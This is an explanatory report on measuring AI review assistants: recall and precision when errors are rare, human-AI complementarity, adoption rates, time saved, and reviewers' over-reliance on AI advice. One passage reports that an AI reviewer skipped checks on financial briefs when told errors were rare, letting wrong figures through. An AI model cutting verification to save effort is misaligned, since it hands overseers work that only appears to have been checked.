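(Chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments. This is a rough guide to precision, since an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The figure doesn't measure recall, because nobody counts the bugs the tool missed.

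### How people search when errors are rare

People also search differently when errors are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The main cause appears to be a higher threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' thresholds shifted towards "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The leading explanation is that searchers demand more evidence before reporting a target and give up sooner. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest effects came from small studies, a possible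 sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and few real reviewers get such quick feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The radiologists wrongly recalled 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not statistically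 significant.

These rates give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the threshold changed as expected. But d′ also rises, from 1.37 to 1.79, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. The laboratory session differed from clinical work in other ways, and the clinical figures pool 14 radiologists, which can make sensitivity look lower than it is for each radiologist.

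An office that tests its reviewers on documents of which half contain errors will probably overestimate both the reviewers' recall in everyday work and the tool's precision. Planting errors at a realistic rate avoids this but requires many more documents.

A second reviewer may not solve the problem either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of errors can develop the same bias, so they tend to miss the same cases. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% will get past both if their misses are independent, but 20% will if they always miss the same ones.

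Reviewers may miss fewer errors if they search before seeing the tool's advice. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing software marks with a mammogram from the start and showing them only after people had searched it themselves. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms.

### The court default-judgment study

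Worledge and colleagues tested assisted review at a realistically low error rate. They recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney. They then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 debt-collection cases and decided whether each of seven legal requirements was met. Both groups had the case files, a checklist and a limit of ten minutes per case.

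Assisted students were right about 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for unassisted students, a difference of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. The table shows the results for 204 case evaluations in each group, with the number of errors caught calculated from the published recall figures.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy, unaided → assisted | Accuracy, tool alone | Defects caught, unaided → assisted | Time saved |
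|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 78% → 88% | 87% | 29 → 31 | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% → 92% | 89% | 13 → 12 | 31% |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 90% → 91% | 93% | 11 → 17 | 24% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% → 95% | 94% | 11 → 12 | 30% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 88% → 93% | 92% | 3 → 3 | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% → 98% | 96% | – | 7% |
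| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% → 99% | 98% | – | 30% |

The accuracy gains were statistically significant for the payment date, the address and the balance, which all require a search through many pages. The time savings were significant for everything except the chain of ownership and the agreement to the debt.

Accuracy barely changed when students judged whether the request matched the complaint, although assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects and unaided students caught 11. Assisted students also rejected about five more sound requests, which offset most of the accuracy gained by catching more defects. Worledge and colleagues describe the change in recall as one or two cases, but the figures imply a difference of six evaluations. Some cases had more than one reviewer, which may explain the discrepancy.

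Adding up all seven requirements shows where the overall improvement came from. The counts are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected, of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| Wrong decisions, of 1,428 | 167 | 91 |
| d′ | 1.92 | 2.58 |
| c | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Assisted students made 76 fewer wrong decisions. They raised 68 fewer false alarms but caught only eight more defects, six of them on a single requirement. Their threshold for flagging an item hardly changed, so the assistant seems to have helped them tell sound items from defective ones. This estimate is rough because it pools very different requirements, but the results are strong evidence of fewer false alarms and weak evidence of fewer missed errors.

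The evidence by severity is similarly limited. For defects that should have blocked a judgment, students caught 8 of 11 without the assistant and 9 of 11 with it. For defects that called for a smaller judgment, they caught 11 of 18 without it and 17 of 18 with it, a gain that came from the same requirement that accounted for most of the overall gain. For defects that called only for an amendment, they caught 38 of 44 without it and 39 of 44 with it, although assisted students accepted 82% of the sound cases in this category, compared with 69% for unaided students.

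When the ten minutes ran out, the software marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so any defect a student had not reached counted as missed. The unaided students were slower, so this rule probably lowered their recall more and may have exaggerated the assistant's effect on missed defects. It would also have raised their accuracy, since about 94% of items were sound and unfinished sound items counted as correct. The effect may be small, because unaided students averaged 49 seconds per requirement, and at that rate seven requirements take under six minutes. The paper does not report how many items went unfinished, and a future study should score them separately.

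The paper does not explain why its results cover only 408 evaluations, when 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792. The answer key is also imperfect. On the write-off balance, where errors dropped most, annotators agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50. A third annotator then settled the label by majority.

The largest uncertainty is whether the benefit would carry over to the court. The students rejected many sound items, but the court rejected none of the 92 sampled requests on these grounds, even though six had defects that should have blocked a judgment. A tool that mainly reduces false alarms is of little use to staff who almost never reject a claim. But court attorneys have less time per case and may miss defects that the students had time to find. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court itself.

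### Complementary performance

Complementary performance means a positive result in this calculation:

Complementary gain = result together − the better of (person alone, tool alone)

In the court study, average accuracy was 88.4% for unaided students, 92.7% for the assistant alone and 93.7% for the two together, a complementary gain of one percentage point. The combination was more accurate than either alone on six of the seven requirements, but Worledge and colleagues did not show that its advantage over the assistant was statistically significant. The study shows that the assistant helped the students, but it is much weaker evidence that the students added to the assistant's accuracy.

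Past research gives reason for caution. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, before most work on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). For decisions between fixed options, which resemble most review work, the loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

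Where people outperformed the AI, the combination gained 0.46 over people alone, and where the AI was stronger, the combination lost 0.54 relative to the AI alone. In one experiment, an AI tool was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. At classifying images of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the tool. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the tool, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the tool. The court assistant was stronger than the students on every requirement, so even a small gain over the assistant alone would be an exception to this pattern.

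The pattern has persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second average uses only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The experiments also vary too widely for the averages to predict how a particular tool will perform. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

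The form of interaction may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. Accuracy rose by 16 points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger, and people improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone. The paper also applied this analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with explanations and could not ask follow-up questions. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Most review assistants are more like the fixed-advice experiment, since the reviewer receives a flag or recommendation and decides what to do with it.

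The person and the tool can also be combined without any advice. In a procedure studied in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), each judges the case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Suppose the office uses its unaided reviewers in this way with the tool that has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. If all their mistakes are independent, an error is caught when the first reviewer and the tool both find it, or when one of them finds it and the second reviewer agrees:

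Recall = (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 90%

The same calculation gives about four wrong rejections among the 950 sound documents, compared with 20 for the reviewers alone. The second reviewer would have to read about 127 documents. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. An error that is hard for one reviewer to catch is often hard for the next, and the rarity of errors biases both in the same direction.

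## Measuring usefulness and time saved

An AI review assistant may be worth using even if reviewers miss as many errors as before, provided it saves them enough time. It may also help them catch more errors but take up too much time to be worth using. Evaluations often call a tool "useful" without separating these effects. The word can mean that reviewers like the tool, that they adopt its suggestions, that they finish sooner, or that the final product is better. These need to be measured separately because a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

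### What reviewers say

Reviewers' opinions are the easiest evidence to collect. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, asked nine experienced developers at the telecoms company to use an AI code reviewer in their daily work for 15 days. Two used it regularly, five sometimes, and two only once. Four of the nine said that it saved them time. The evaluation relied on a survey, so it can't show whether they were right.

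Ramesh and colleagues also cite an earlier industrial study in which AI-assisted reviewers caught more bugs but took longer to close *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code). Some of the AI's suggestions were redundant or wrong. A developer in that study could truthfully have said that the tool was useful even though it slowed reviews down.

People who rate a tool favourably may also be assuming that somebody will check its output. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating systematic reviews, which gather and summarise the research on a question. Of the 118 papers that gave a purely positive assessment of a language-model tool, 52% also reported that the tool was less reliable or performed less well than its role required.

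Surveys are better at finding out why people stop using a tool, because they can pick up complaints that a count of bugs would miss. Four of the Ericsson developers complained that their tool's reviews sometimes just explained the code, and three complained that it focused on irrelevant areas.

### What reviewers adopt

Adoption is harder evidence than opinion because it records what people did:

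Adoption rate = suggestions adopted ÷ suggestions made

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) measured how often developers adopted reviewers' suggestions, using 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change altered the same line, brought the code closer to the suggestion than to the original, and survived into the final version. Developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers.

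The agents and the people each contributed roughly 14,500 adopted suggestions, although the agents' adoption rate was much lower, because the agents made 88,011 suggestions and the people made 25,673. For every AI suggestion that developers adopted, there were five that they did not adopt, compared with fewer than one for human reviewers. How much of a burden this is depends on how long a bad suggestion takes to dismiss, which an adoption rate does not measure.

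An unadopted suggestion may still have been useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had replied to. In 28.7% of cases the suggested code was wrong, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or the developers had already dealt with the issue. But in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in another way, so the tool had probably pointed to something worth fixing. These shares may not hold for unadopted suggestions in general, because at least 85% of the conversations that an AI agent started got no reply.

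Measuring adoption also favors suggestions that are easy to accept. Suppose one tool in the invented office makes 100 suggestions about date formats, and reviewers accept 90 because each takes a second. Another tool raises 20 doubts about whether an invoice matches its contract. Reviewers accept eight of them, which stops eight wrong payments. The first tool has an adoption rate of 90% and the second 40%, so a supplier judged on adoption would build the first.

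Adoption also doesn't guarantee an improvement. On average, the AI suggestions that developers adopted made the code slightly more complex, while the human suggestions they adopted made it slightly simpler. A better way to measure usefulness would be to have an expert judge a random sample of adopted and unadopted suggestions for correctness and severity, and to count a problem as solved no matter how the reviewer solved it.

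### Faster decisions on code

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined both speed and quality in 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects that had moved from human reviewers to language models and then to AI agents. They measured speed as the number of days from opening a pull request to deciding on it, per thousand lines of changed code. This fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that adopted agents rapidly. Projects that had rushed to adopt the earlier language-model reviewers started at 5.4 days and showed no significant change.

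Quality did not improve, but the researchers measured it by warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines, rather than by bugs. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78% to 94% of those where AI took part. Most of the gap came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which a tool that reviews everything will trigger automatically. The result therefore gives no reason to think reviews got better, but it is only weak evidence that they got worse.

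The gain in speed is also hard to interpret. The projects changed in other ways over the period, and a pull request can wait for days without anyone working on it. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, an agent often posted a summary and a person then replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. Decisions may have come sooner because the agent had inspected the code well, or because the person had stopped inspecting it.

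### Revised reviews at ICLR 2025

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a tool from changes that would have happened anyway. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The tool checked selected peer reviews and sent the reviewers private feedback on vague criticisms, questions that the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

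Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the tool's effect. It leaves out 3,521 reviews that the researchers had selected for feedback but that received none, mostly because the tool found nothing to improve. Even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group.

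Reviewers adopted about 18% of the 69,836 individual suggestions, according to an AI judge. Some of these changes required little thought. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The tool suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. In another case, the tool corrected an oversight. A reviewer had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, and the tool pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead.

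In Thakkar and colleagues' study, two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89% of them. But the pairs came only from reviews whose writers had incorporated more than 60% of the feedback, so the figure doesn't describe revised reviews in general. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, and the paper cites evidence that length biases people who judge reviews.

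Authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer had been assigned the tool. That may reflect a better discussion, but it is also extra work for them. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly (32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without). None of these outcomes shows whether reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

### Time saved over the whole job

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that time saved is a comparison between two complete workflows, one with the tool and one without. For a review assistant, the assisted side includes:

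Total time = prompting + waiting + checking + repair + later rework

Time saved = 1 − (mean total time with the tool ÷ mean total time without it)

Suppose a reviewer in the invented office takes 20 minutes to review a document unaided, and later corrections take an average of one minute. With the assistant, the reviewer spends two minutes on prompting and waiting, nine on checking the output and two on repairing its mistakes, and later corrections take three. Counting only the time up to the decision, the assistant cuts the total from 20 minutes to 13, a saving of 35%. Including later corrections, it cuts the total from 21 minutes to 16, a saving of 24%.

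Waiting time counts toward the total only if the reviewer can't do other work in the meantime. Errors that nobody discovers cause no rework, so the hours don't include them and the office has to report missed errors alongside the hours. If it later puts a price on missed errors, it should leave out any rework it has already counted as time.

Prompting, waiting and checking limit how much time even a perfect tool can save. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. On one set of these tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If every draft were perfect, the expert would work 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.6 times as fast as without GPT-5. If the expert had to start again on the 61% of drafts that were not rated better than an expert's own work, they would work only 1.12 times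 as fast. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's time.

The easiest way to save time is to check less. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo re-examines, consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. Measuring only time would show a 30% saving and miss the drop in accuracy. The law students in the court study, by contrast, became both faster and more accurate.

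Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs and counted how many of the nine figures in each brief it checked. When the reviewer was told that 3% of the drafts contained an error, although the true rate was 30%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Every missed error was in a figure the reviewer had not checked. This is not direct evidence about people, but it shows how a saving in effort can come entirely from skipped checks.

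### Two ways to average

A single "percentage saved" can also depend on how the evaluator averages. Suppose the office times three documents both ways:

| Document | Minutes without tool | Minutes with tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short claim | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary claim | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Long contract | 90 | 54 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 40 | 31 | 1.1 |

Ratio of mean times = 31 ÷ 40 = 0.775, a saving of 22.5%

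Mean of the ratios = (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 1.1, a slowdown of 10%

Both calculations are correct. The tool slows down the review of most documents but saves a lot of time on the long one. The mean of the ratios gives each document equal weight, while the ratio of means gives each minute equal weight. Lijo recommends the ratio of means because managers usually want to know how many hours they have saved. The individual rows also show that if the office used the tool only for long contracts, the total would fall from 120 minutes to 84, a saving of 30%.

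Many studies report a third summary, the *geometric mean* of the ratios, because a standard statistical analysis of the logarithm of time produces it. Here it is the cube root of 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.6, or 1.03, a slowdown of about 3%.

A reviewer can't read the same document for the first time twice, so a trial usually times some documents with the tool and others without it. This gives a mean time for each group but no ratio of the two times for any single document. The group means are enough to estimate the ratio of means, but they can only narrow the mean of the ratios, and the share of documents on which the tool helped, to a range.

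### Believed and measured savings

The best-known comparison of believed and measured time savings concerns writing code rather than reviewing it. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so, as Lijo notes, they misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points.

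In Lijo's reanalysis of the same data, the size of the slowdown depends on the averaging method. The geometric mean gives the published 19%, and the ratio of means gives 24%. The data are also compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without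 it.

Timing had also become harder, because developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so equal times did not always mean equal results. The same problems could affect a trial of a review assistant if reviewers could choose which documents to submit or work on several at once. An office can prevent selective submission by assigning the documents itself.

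AI users now believe they gain far more than these measurements show. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains. The tools have improved since the trials, so the survey may be closer to the truth than the 2025 estimates were, but it can't replace timed work.

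### Extracting data for systematic reviews

Systematic reviewers copy thousands of facts from published studies into tables, such as the number of patients in each group, so researchers can measure time and accuracy on the same work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction by versions of Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The comparison took place within six systematic reviews already under way, and the adjudicators did not know which method had produced each answer.

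| 9,341 data items from 63 studies | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The results are good evidence that saving this time did not reduce accuracy, but it is less certain that accuracy improved. The published margins of error are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent, although items from the same study share a reader and a source. Gartlehner and colleagues also found it hard to track time consistently. Because 41 minutes is a median, multiplying it by the number of studies (63) would not give the total time saved.

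Other evaluations count only the machine's time. *AI-driven evidence synthesis* compares Claude's 88.8 seconds per trial with 15 to 20 minutes for manual extraction, although a person would still need to check the output. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* reports times with and without human review. Extraction alone took 26.6 seconds. With human review it took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than a person working alone.

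The saving also depends on which human process the tool replaces. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, reviewers spent 21.6 hours extracting data from 75 trials by hand, and a second person spent 10.7 hours verifying them. A reviewer needed 17.9 hours to check and correct the output of an older text-mining tool. If the second person still verifies everything, the tool saves 3.7 hours, or 17%. If the reviewer's check replaces both human steps, the tool saves 14.4 hours, or 45%, but only one person checks the data instead of two.

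Small trials suggest that AI assistance saves time, but they can't establish how much. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a randomised trial in which assistance saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per task, or about 23%, with an interval from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster. Accuracy was 100% in both conditions, but with only 9 and 11 answers to score, the trial could easily have missed a difference. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers cut their average time per item from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds while their accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

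Abogunrin, Muir and colleagues (2025), in *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, collected 25 studies of automation in systematic reviews, and 17 of them reported time savings of more than 50%. The results were self-reported, and 14 of the 25 studies came from a search of conference presentations. None of the studies measured the effect on costs.

### Work saved over sampling

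Before extracting data, systematic reviewers screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find the relevant papers. A ranking tool puts the papers most likely to be relevant first, so that reviewers can stop before the end. The standard measure of its benefit is *work saved over sampling*, which *SWIFT-Review* defines in a form equivalent to:

Work saved = share of papers left unread − (1 − target recall)

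Suppose 40 of 1,000 papers are relevant and the target recall is 95%, or 38 papers. If reviewers working down the ranked list find the 38th relevant paper after reading 300 papers, they can leave 700 unread.

Work saved = 0.70 − 0.05 = 65%

The formula subtracts 5% because a reviewer who read the papers in random order would, on average, reach 95% recall with 5% of them unread. A score of zero means the ranking is no better than random order.

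The measure is convenient for comparing ranking tools on old collections, and *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) still uses it for language models. But real reviewers may not achieve the saving because, as *Prioritising references for systematic reviews with RobotAnalyst* points out, they don't know how many relevant papers remain and so can't know when they have reached 95% recall. Evaluators can calculate the score only after someone has screened the whole collection. In the example, stopping at the 300th paper also means missing two relevant papers, which may be unacceptable in a medical review.

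Scores from different collections are not directly comparable either. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the highest possible score depends on the share of relevant papers. It is about 90% when one paper in 20 is relevant, but less than 50% when half are. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a corrected score that equals the share of irrelevant papers left unread at the target recall. In the example, reviewers leave 698 of the 960 irrelevant papers unread, or 73%. *Performance of active learning models for screening prioritization in systematic reviews* instead counts how many papers reviewers must read before they find each relevant one, which avoids choosing a target recall in advance.

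All these measures count papers rather than time. *Assessing the Ability of ChatGPT to Screen Articles for Systematic Reviews* (2023) estimates, rather than measures, a saving of more than 24 hours by assuming that each paper takes about a minute. The papers at the bottom of a good ranking are probably the quickest to reject. If the 700 unread papers in the example would have taken 30 seconds each and the other 300 take two minutes each, stopping early saves 350 of 950 minutes, or 37% of the time, although the reviewers skip 70% of the papers.

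## Measuring whether reviewers follow good advice and resist bad advice

Assisted reviewers can err by accepting the tool's mistakes or by rejecting its good advice, so evaluators need to measure reviewers' responses separately for cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong.

### Why the agreement rate is a poor measure

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's advice. The invented office's tool is right on 895 of 1,000 documents. Suppose the reviewers overrule it on 105. If those are the 105 it got wrong, every final decision will be right. If it got those 105 right and the reviewers accept all its mistakes, only 790 decisions will be right. The agreement rate is 89.5% in both cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. When a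 tool is right two-thirds of the time and people agree with it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

A reviewer who agrees with the tool might also have made the same decision alone. This happens often when errors are rare and both the reviewer and the tool pass most documents. The *switch rate* avoids this problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. But a high switch rate is good only if the tool was usually right in those disagreements. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates. They conclude that neither statistic shows whether people relied on the tool appropriately.

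### First answer, advice and final answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed recording, for each case, the person's first answer without help, the tool's advice, and the person's final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) used this method with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians chose an answer alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The paper gives some of the counts below, and the rest follow by subtraction.

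| First answer | CORA's advice | Final answer | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Not counted |
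| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues use only the first four rows, where either the person or the tool was right at the start, but not both. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice:

Relative AI reliance = 110 ÷ (110 + 61) = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice:

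Relative self-reliance = 31 ÷ (31 + 17) = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both following good advice and resisting bad advice. Someone who accepted all advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignored it all would score the reverse.

Without the reviewer's first answer, an evaluator will blame the tool for mistakes the reviewer would have made anyway. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that the traditional definition of over-reliance uses only the advice and the final answer. CORA's advice was wrong in 92 of the physicians' decisions, and the final answer was also wrong in 61 of those, so the traditional definition would put over-reliance at 66%. But in 44 of the 61, the physician had been wrong before seeing CORA's answer. In the 48 decisions where the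 physician started out right, the physician switched to a wrong answer in 17, or 35%.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, even though physicians gave in to wrong advice about a third of the time. It rose because they had 171 chances to correct a mistake and only 48 to be misled. If those numbers had been reversed, physicians behaving the same way would have corrected about 31 answers and spoiled about 61. A tool can therefore raise or lower the accuracy of the same reviewers even if they treat its advice the same way.

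The physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but relative self-reliance counts only 17 of these changes. In the other six cases, CORA had given the same right answer as the physician, so the change cannot be over-reliance. These six changes may have been slips or second thoughts, but an evaluation should still report them because they are errors introduced during assisted review.

They are also a reason for caution about the 110 corrections. If physicians sometimes changed their minds without prompting from CORA, some may have corrected their answers just by thinking again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effect of thinking again from the effect of CORA's advice. A control group that reconsidered its answers without seeing advice would have made this possible.

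### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians' ratings of the citations predicted whether they would follow CORA:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 93 ÷ 121 = 76.9% | 17 ÷ 50 = 34.0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 ÷ 23 = 34.8% | 23 ÷ 25 = 92.0% |

When CORA gave a wrong answer, physicians who had started with the right one kept it 92% of the time if none of CORA's citations seemed to support the wrong answer, but only 34.8% of the time if one did.

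It was reasonable for them to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where the majority found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the rest. A supportive citation was a useful clue on average, but it was falsely reassuring in the few cases where CORA was wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

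The size of the effect is uncertain because the 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. The researchers also did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who had already begun to doubt their first answer may have been more likely to rate the passages as supportive. Difficult questions may also have led to both uncertain first answers and plausible citations for the wrong option. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely share their subject, or with no passages.

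### Asking for a first answer or comparing separate groups

Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice. The alternative is to randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the tool, and to show the assisted group its advice from the start. Both methods distort the result, but in different ways.

Asking reviewers for a first answer, before they see the AI's advice, changes the behaviour under study. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real jobs nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the advice. Reviewers may also become attached to their first answer, which would raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance. Giving a first answer may also improve the review by making reviewers examine the document properly, as searching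 first seemed to do in Kunar's mammogram experiment. An office that measures resistance to bad advice this way, but shows the advice immediately in everyday work, may therefore overestimate how well its reviewers resist it.

Comparing separate groups of assisted and unaided reviewers preserves the ordinary workflow, but it doesn't show what each assisted reviewer would have decided alone. Evaluators can still split the results by whether the tool was right, as researchers have done in fact-checking. If the tool gives wrong advice on 100 documents, for example, unaided reviewers might get 80 of them right and assisted reviewers 60. The advice may have misled reviewers on 20 documents and changed nothing else, or it may have misled them on 40 and helped them on the 20 they would have got wrong alone, by prompting a closer look. Over-reliance could therefore be anywhere from 25% (20 ÷ 80) to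 50% (40 ÷ 80). The comparison also needs more reviewers, because the two groups may differ by chance.

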